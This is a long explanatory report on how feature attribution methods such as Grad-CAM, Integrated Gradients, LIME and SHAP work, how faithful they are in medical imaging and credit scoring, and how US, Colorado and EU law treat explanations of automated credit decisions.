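# Attribution maps as explanations in medicine, credit and law: how far regulators and clinicians rely on them, and how reliable they are

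## How attribution maps work and what it means for one to be faithful

Feature attribution techniques give each input feature of an AI model a number for its contribution to one particular output. A feature might be a pixel in a scan or an income figure on a loan application. For images, software usually overlays the numbers on the picture as colours to produce an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map or heat map. Developers use these techniques because a large neural network carries out millions of arithmetic steps that nobody can read as reasons. Nearly all attributions are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after training and they play no part in how the model reaches its output. Medicine and finance adopted these techniques under different rules, since some credit laws require reasons for a refusal, while the US medical device regulator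 has mostly cleared products on evidence of performance.

Suppose a radiologist opens a chest X-ray on which a program has printed "pneumonia, 87%" and laid a red patch over the lower right lung. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026) call overlays like this the most widely used explanation method in radiology. The radiologist will probably take the patch to show both where the pneumonia is and that the model used that part of the lung to reach its answer. But the patch could correctly mark the pneumonia even if the model based its answer on something else.

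In credit, the equivalent of an attribution map is a ranked list. Software scores every feature of the application and sorts the scores. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives such a list for one borrower, in which the size of the loan accounts for about 2.5 percentage points of the estimated probability of default. The lender turns the top few features into phrases, so a refused applicant might receive a letter that gives two principal reasons, high debt and a recent default. (In the United States, the law requires this letter, called an adverse action notice.) The applicant will take the reasons as the cause of the refusal, and very likely as advice on what to fix.

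Whether either reader is right depends on how the numbers came about.

### The main methods

Here $f$ is the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is an input with $d$ features, and $f(x)$ is the output, such as a probability of pneumonia.

**Gradients.** The simplest method measures how fast the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which software computes for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. But the slope at a point can be a poor guide to which features produced the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although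 moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, when a model is already certain of pneumonia, the pixels that made it certain can get little or no credit.

**Grad-CAM.** Image networks of the convolutional type pass a picture through layers of filters, and each filter yields a small grid of numbers, a feature map, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last of these layers. They average the gradient of the score $y^c$ for class $c$ over the $Z$ cells of each feature map $A^k$, which gives that map a weight:

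$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Then they add up the feature maps with these weights and drop everything negative:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Software stretches the resulting grid over the original picture. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 by 14 cells. On a chest film 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide, so the smooth outline of a coloured patch comes from the stretching and holds no information about the model. Evidence against the class does not appear, because the last step in computing the grid removes it.

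**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat slopes by adding up gradients along a whole path. The user first picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input against which the method measures each feature's contribution; for images they suggest an entirely black one. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

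In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path bring the sum within about 5% of that difference.

The drawback is that the attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets one half, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets everything and the first gets nothing. The model and prediction are the same in both cases, and both answers are correct relative to their baselines. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is also zero for any pixel that matches the baseline,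 so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets no credit even if the model relies on it. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a model for collapsed lung should detect the air around the lung.

**LIME.** This method needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random selections of the patches, and record the model's output each time. They weight every altered copy $z$ by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. To these results they fit a small linear model $g$ over the presence or absence of patches, which they write as $z'$, by minimising

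$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

subject to a limit on how many patches $g$ may use. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues are frank about where it breaks down. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find. And a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" does so on a property of the whole image, which no selection of patches can express.

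**Shapley values.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players. Features join one at a time, in some order, and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

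$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given $v$, this is the only additive attribution with three properties they considered desirable: the contributions sum to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature never loses credit when its effect grows.

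The theorem does not specify what it means for a feature to be "absent", and a credit model cannot run with the income field empty. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the features that are present. To make that computable, they usually treat the features as independent and fill in the missing values from other applicants. Sarpong and Commey point out that this gives the same result as the definition only when the features are independent. Income and loan size are not, so the calculation may score imaginary applicants with very low incomes and very large loans.

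For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If higher income raises the score, an applicant's income counts against them to the extent that it is below average. A lender who averages over approved borrowers will therefore get different values from one who averages over all applicants, even for the same model and application. An exact calculation for $d$ features needs $2^d$ evaluations, which is impractical beyond about 20 features, so software samples the combinations of features, except for models built from decision trees, where a fast exact method exists.

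### One refusal, several correct answers

These methods can disagree even on a very small model, such as one that refuses credit if an applicant has high debt or a recent default. In this example, the applicant has both. The model outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and "removing" a feature means setting it to its harmless value.

Either the debt or the default is enough to trigger a refusal, so removing one feature at a time doesn't change the decision and gives each a contribution of zero. A reader might conclude that neither mattered. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. In each order, the first feature added turns an approval into a refusal and gets 1, and the second changes nothing and gets 0. Each feature is first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half.

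A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the output. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define it as a set of features that would flip the decision if all of them changed, and that contains no smaller set that would also flip it. The only such set for this applicant is debt and default together.

Now let a different lender refuse only if debt is high *and* there is a recent default. The same applicant is refused again. The table sets the two rules side by side. (For the gradient methods, write OR as $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ and AND as $x_1x_2$.)

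| Method | OR rule: debt, default | AND rule: debt, default |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient at the applicant | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| What must change | both | either one |

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use this pair of rules, with a third feature that neither rule uses, to show what importance weights leave out. An applicant who reads "debt one half, default one half" cannot tell whether paying off the debt would be enough, as it would with the second lender, or would achieve nothing, as with the first. LIME's coefficients don't settle this either. Fitted to all four combinations under the OR rule, LIME gives each feature a coefficient between zero and one half, depending on how steeply the sample weights fall with distance from the applicant.

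These numbers are all correct. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes the difference in terms of necessity and sufficiency. A feature value is necessary if changing it alone would change the output, and sufficient if it guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. High debt is sufficient but not necessary under the OR rule, and necessary but not sufficient under the AND rule, yet its Shapley value is one half in both cases. The same gap appeared on a German credit dataset with 20 features, where changing any one of the three top-ranked features flipped the prediction in fewer than half of the attempts, whereas changing the other 17 together almost always did. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because changing 17 features allows more ways to flip a prediction than changing one, but it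 does show that removing a top-ranked reason would not necessarily help the applicant.

A second problem is that a feature can contribute to a score without affecting the decision based on it. In another of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples, the system acts whenever a score reaches 1. The score is $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$, which comes to 22 when all three features equal 1. The third feature gets the largest Shapley value, 10, while the others get 6 each. Yet it cannot affect the decision, because the score already reaches 1 if either of the other features is present, and the third adds nothing if both are absent. A lender who computes attributions for a risk score and gives them as reasons for a refusal could make this error.

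Methods that agree in the table can disagree in other cases. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) ask what a score of zero means under each definition. It may mean that the model ignores the feature everywhere, or only that the output does not vary with the feature at this one input, as in the OR case. It may mean that a model retrained without the feature would predict equally well. Or it may mean that changing the feature in the world would not change the outcome. This last is a causal claim about borrowers and diseases, which a calculation on the model cannot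 establish by itself. The paper concludes that methods aimed at different definitions should not be used interchangeably in an analysis or compared on the same benchmark.

### Faithfulness, and what people mistake for it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier papers had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output or, in testable terms, how correctly it describes what the output depends on. As the OR example shows, an attribution is faithful as an answer to a particular question about dependence, and its reader has to know which question that is.

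Durak and colleagues recount how models trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays have learned to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on whether a lung has collapsed. When a model relies on the drain, a map that highlights it is faithful but implausible, and is valuable because it exposes the fault. If the map instead highlights the edge of the lung, it is plausible but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues consider this case more worrying, because nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation.

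Attribution maps can expose shortcuts. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they rebalanced the pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement is independent evidence that the maps had identified something real in that network, but it doesn't establish that the method is reliable in general.

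Localization means marking where a finding lies in an image. It is easy to measure because experts can outline the lesion, but people can easily confuse it with faithfulness. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) note in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast MRI, that a map may cover a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way software prepared it. A map that extends beyond the outline may still be faithful if the model uses the area around the lesion.

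An attribution method is stable if it gives similar attributions for similar inputs with similar outputs. Stability and faithfulness don't guarantee each other, although Jacovi and Goldberg find that many researchers use stability to test faithfulness, assuming that a model's reasoning is similar for similar cases. A procedure that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly stable but would not describe any model. Raskutti and colleagues likewise warn that a result can be stable and still answer the wrong question. Faithful attributions can be unstable because models have thresholds. Under the OR rule, for example, the one-at-a-time contribution of debt should jump from 0 to 1 if the applicant's default drops off the record.

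An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who saw those highlights would learn when to trust the system and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer. An experiment in which explanations help doctors therefore wouldn't establish that the explanations are faithful.

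### Why there is usually no ground truth

Researchers can score a diagnostic model by comparing its output with a biopsy or an expert panel's judgment, but they normally have nothing to compare an explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people cannot supply the correct answers, because anyone who understood the model well enough to label its reasons would not need the explanation. Labels of what the model *should* have used, such as outlines of lesions, measure an explanation's plausibility. The OR rule shows a deeper difficulty, because "the contribution of debt" has no single value even when we know the model's output in every case. Anyone who tests an attribution therefore has to choose which question it should answer, and that choice can determine whether it passes. For example, *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) includes an image benchmark with two features, either of which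 is enough to produce the output, and expects a good method to credit them equally. Removing one feature at a time fails this test, even though it correctly shows how the output changes when only that feature is removed.

Faithfulness is usually tested indirectly, by erasing the regions a map marks as important and seeing whether the model's output falls. Selvaraju and colleagues used a similar test as their reference, masking one patch of the image at a time and recording the change in the score. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.254 for their method, Grad-CAM, and 0.261 for a sharper variant, against 0.168 to 0.220 for older methods. They concluded that their method was the most faithful available. However, the correlations are low, and the reference is itself an attribution method, the one that gives zero to both features under the OR rule. If a patient has pneumonia in both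 lungs and either lung would be enough for the model to detect it, masking one at a time will make both look irrelevant.

Erasing pixels also produces images unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may fall only because the input is unfamiliar. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data from a fault in the model or in the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead. Poolpol and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed with the way they removed pixels. Radiology studies have rarely tested the quality of their explanations. Durak and colleagues cite a review of deep-learning studies published between 2016 and early 2021, in which 179 included some form of explanation and one used a formal measure of its quality.

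Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and kinds of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use. They consider it futile to ask simply whether a method is faithful, because any simplification of a complex model will fail on some inputs. The evidence on how faithful methods are, and whether that is enough, is indirect. Mathematical proofs show what attributions of a given form cannot reveal about any sufficiently rich model. Laboratory tests on medical images alter the model or the image and check whether the map changes. Experiments on doctors compare their decisions with and without explanations to measure benefit and harm. Tests on credit models examine whether different methods give the same reasons and whether acting on a reason would change the decision. Enforcement and court cases show what regulators and judges do when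 a company's stated reasons turn out to be wrong.

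## What credit, data protection and AI laws require of an explanation

Since 1976, Congress has required American lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused. Newer laws require different information. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the EU's AI Act entitles them to "the main elements of the decision taken". A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 entitles them to a description of software's role in the decision. None of these laws mentions feature attribution. Whether an attribution would satisfy them depends on what information each law requires and whether the explanation must be accurate or only understandable.

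| Law | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Lender to refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | In force |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Lender to refused applicant | The credit score it used and the key factors behind that score | In force |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | Business using the software to the person affected | The software's role; data sources on request; human review | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
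| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | Organisation behind the automated decision to the person concerned, on request | Meaningful information about the logic involved | In force |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (EU) | Developer to the organisation using a high-risk system | Enough transparency to interpret and oversee the output | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Organisation using the system to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Uncertain before 2 December 2027 |

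### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and its requirement that lenders give reasons for refusals makes discrimination harder to hide. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant fell short of the minimum score is not enough.

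The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is in effect a faithfulness requirement. The lender may not substitute a more plausible reason for the real one, even when the applicant will not understand how the real factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness.

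Applicants do not learn much from a lawful notice, however. The lender must name the factor but need not explain how or why it counted against them, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Lenders do not have to give a fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. If a model uses several hundred inputs, the four named may account for a small part of what affected the score, and the lender does not have to disclose how small.

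The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons, and both of them are feature attributions. They assume a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. One way is to take the applicants who finished at or slightly above the pass mark, average their points on each factor, and list the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. The other way uses the averages for all applicants. If $s_i$ is the applicant's points on factor $i$ and $\bar{s}_i$ is the average in the reference group, both methods rank the factors by the shortfall

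$$\bar{s}_i - s_i$$

For a scorecard, this is the Shapley value for linear models given in the previous section, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, with its sign reversed. Regulators had therefore approved an attribution method, with a choice of two baselines, before Lundberg and Lee published SHAP.

The choice of baseline can change the letter. Take an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 150 and an applicant who scores 105:

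| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just-passing applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 75 | 35 | 50 | 10 |
| Debt | 35 | 50 | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| Length of residence | 30 | 40 | 10 | 42 | 12 |
| Total | 105 | 165 | 60 | 152 | 47 |

A lender who gives two reasons would write "payment history and debt" on the first comparison and "debt and length of residence" on the second. Both letters are lawful. The shortfalls in the first comparison add up to the applicant's distance from the average applicant, and those in the second to the distance from the minimum passing score. Neither pair of reasons reliably shows what would change the decision. If this applicant matched the just-passing group on debt and length of residence, the total would be 142, still 8 points short.

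Boosted trees and neural networks are harder to explain because they do not award points for each factor, so there is nothing to subtract. A lender can use an attribution method to produce the missing numbers and rely on a clause that allows any other method with "substantially similar" results. But the commentary gives no test for similarity when neither approved method can run on the model. If a lender refuses applicants for either high debt or a recent default, and an applicant has both, removing one feature at a time would miss both reasons, even though the commentary forbids the lender to exclude them, whereas a Shapley calculation would name them. Whether an attribution satisfies Regulation B therefore depends on the method and the model, and the lender bears the risk of a breach.

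Lenders must also draw their reasons from the stage or stages of the process that led to the refusal. If the model passes an applicant and a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model scored the same factors. If the score neither passes nor fails the applicant and the officer refuses after further review, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. An attribution computed on the model therefore can't explain the first refusal and can only partly explain the second.

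A second federal statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires its own set of reasons. A lender who relied on a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. The Act defines key factors by their effect on the score and requires them to be listed in order of importance, which again describes an attribution. But these factors explain only the score, which may be just one input to the lender's model. A credit bureau's list might begin with high card balances when the lender refused because of a short employment history. The CFPB therefore treats the two duties as separate, and a lender who sends only the key factors has not met its duty under ECOA.

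If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out. An applicant's rights over a rental record therefore depend on how the lender obtained it.

### When the lender cannot find its own reasons

Under Regulation B, lenders must tell applicants why they were refused credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that this duty applies even when an algorithm is too complex for anyone to identify the reasons accurately, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This is about as close as a federal agency has come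 to a rule on attribution in credit, and it would allow lenders to use attribution if they could show that it was accurate.

A second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the wording of the notice. Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons next to tick boxes, and the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the closest one when the model had used something else. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. Even when an attribution method ranks features correctly, the notice can be inaccurate, because someone has to translate "feature 212" into a phrase the applicant can understand.

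Neither circular has been in effect since 12 May 2025, when the CFPB withdrew both along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, which writes for consumers' lawyers, counted 67 (NCLC 2025). The CFPB cited a general policy against guidance that adds to compliance costs and a plan to do less enforcement, without criticising the content of either circular. It described the withdrawal as a pause for review.

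NCLC is an advocacy group, but its statement that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations are unchanged can be checked against the official commentary, which still requires accuracy. Most of what the circulars contained follows from that commentary. Under Appendix C of the regulation, lenders still do not comply by ticking the closest listed reason if it was not the factor they used. The explicit demand that lenders validate post-hoc explanations is gone, but a lender who has never checked an attribution can hardly know that it describes the factors accurately.

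The larger change is that checking explanations will fall to the supervisors who can examine a bank's models. ECOA allows applicants to sue, but a refused applicant sees only the letter and cannot compare it with the model.

### What bank examiners look for

In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced its guidance on managing model risk. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) also rescinded a 1997 examination guide for credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. The new guidance does not cover generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*).

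The OCC addressed AI more broadly on 4 November 2026, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence" in ordinary business. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the term covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence" and follows the wording of a recent executive order. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses.

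The framework lists explainability as one of several factors a bank may weigh when deciding how risky a use is, along with the consequences of the decision, how easily the bank could reverse it, and how sensitive the data are. It also states that outcomes can be harder to explain when these systems are opaque, and that a bank's legal obligations are unchanged. It sets no standard for an explanation and gives examiners no test of whether stated reasons match the model. As Morrison Foerster note, it contains no enforceable requirements. Schroeder (2026) adds in a Reuters report, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, that banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it does not bind them like a rule.

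Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does nothing about models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The first demand is already largely met in law, because Regulation B applies to a refusal whatever technology the lender used. The audits would be new, and they would address the gap that remains. A bank can formally comply by sending every rejected applicant four reasons, and the framework does not require examiners to recompute them.

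### Colorado: the role of the software

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but never put it into operation. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, as narrower, and notes that California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day as the bill. The new law covers software that "materially influences" decisions about credit, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. According to Mondaq's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law*, it also drops exemptions that the 2024 act had offered to some federally regulated businesses, which brings more companies within its scope.

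Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a business that makes a decision against someone has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can correct wrong data, but not scores or predictions. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

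The statute does not require a business to give the reasons for the outcome. A business could write that a model produced a score, that an employee relied heavily on the score, and that the data came from a credit bureau and the application form, without having to say which facts counted against the person. An attribution would therefore be unnecessary, and it would also be insufficient by itself, because a ranking of features does not describe the model's role in a decision.

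Attributions are relevant elsewhere in the statute, in the definition of meaningful human review. The reviewer must have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output", but need not be given source code, model weights or other trade secrets. For a complex model, a post-hoc attribution is the obvious way to supply those factors. The definition does not explicitly require them to be accurate, but the reviewer must consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output, which should offer some protection against a misleading list.

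Lenders can send one letter for both laws if their ECOA notice also contains what Colorado requires. In practice they will keep the principal reasons and add a few lines on the software's role. A business may withhold trade secrets if it tells the consumer it has done so.

The state's Department of Law has now adopted rules detailing these duties. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the rules extend to decisions about existing accounts and set out when a company may decline a request for human review. The US Chamber of Commerce had opposed the timetable while the rules were in draft, and its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only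 to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this statement was not binding. For consumers, the same vagueness is a reason to expect little enforcement at first, since the law gives individuals no right to sue.

### The European dispute over a "right to explanation"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person reach a human, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their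 significance and likely consequences.

Recital 71, part of the preamble, lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards that people should have, but the word "explanation" does not appear in either article. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create duties, and this gap led to a long academic dispute.

Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, assumed that the GDPR would create a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disputed this in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general, which a company can give before any decision, from the reasons for a particular decision, which it can give only afterwards. They read the binding articles as guaranteeing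 only the general explanation. They also pointed out that the legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation in a binding article but left it in the preamble.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, thought that the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a single decision does not hold for real models. Someone who understands how a model treats its inputs, and knows their own inputs, can usually work out why they got their result. They added that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. An attribution concerns a single decision, so Wachter and colleagues would have placed it outside the right to explanation, yet the reader learns little from it about how the system works.

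### What the Court of Justice decided

Two cases about credit scores have settled much of what the law requires of an explanation. In the first, SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), a woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It described its method in general terms but refused to disclose the individual elements and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

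The Court rejected the last argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the bureau would say the lender had decided and the lender would not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

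American law solves the same problem by requiring the lender both to pass on the key factors behind the bureau's score and to give the principal reasons for its own decision. In Europe, the duty depends on how loan officers use the score. If they truly weigh it against other evidence, the score no longer counts as a decision and the duty to explain it no longer applies. The same reasoning might one day apply to a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a diagnostic program, but the Court has not considered such a case.

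The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), was about the content of the explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Information she later obtained from Dun & Bradstreet suggested that her creditworthiness was very good. The Vienna court hearing the dispute noticed the contradiction and, with an expert's advice, considered ordering the firm to hand over the formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It asked the Court of Justice how much disclosure the GDPR required.

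The judges held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result it produced for them. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step meets this duty, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company. The CFPB had reached the same conclusion in the circular it withdrew about ten weeks after this judgment.

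The Court then gave the example of a credit profile, where the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed for the GDPR in 2017 in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. The Court did not make this form compulsory or rule out others.

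The Court did not discuss feature attributions, so any view of whether they would be sufficient is an inference. A ranking of features alone probably would not be, because it does not show an applicant how different data would have changed the result. A ranking that included this information and a short account of how the scoring works would be much more likely to be sufficient.

The word "actually" makes accuracy part of the European duty too. A company can check a counterfactual by entering the altered data and running the model once, but there is no comparable check for an attribution. A verified counterfactual can still be unhelpful. Most refusals have many counterfactuals, and some, such as "if you were ten years older", describe changes the applicant cannot make.

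The judges were stricter about trade secrets than Colorado's legislators. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret cannot simply withhold it and say so. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would put a business secret at risk.

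The revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a further right. When a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and can ask for a review. Unlike the GDPR, the directive does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a lender can no longer avoid explaining a score by having an employee approve it.

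### The AI Act and its postponement

The AI Act differs in that it regulates systems first and then individual decisions. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include most software that scores people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 sets out developers' duties to the organisations that use their systems, which the Act calls deployers. A high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a developer whose system has no such ability may have nothing to describe. The instructions must also report how accurate the system is, but they need not report how accurate its explanations are. A bank could therefore receive a credit model with a well-documented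 error rate and an untested attribution tool.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, override it, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". These surely include attribution tools, and this is the closest the Act comes to naming them, though it does not make them compulsory. But because overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, a deployer has grounds to complain about an attribution that misleads its staff.

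Only Article 86 gives the affected person a right. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation of the system's role resembles what Colorado requires, and the main elements resemble the principal reasons required by US credit law. An attribution could help explain the model's contribution to the main elements, but the decision may also rest on a manager's judgment or a bank's policy. The article sets no express standard of accuracy, although an explanation that misdescribed the decision could hardly count as meaningful.

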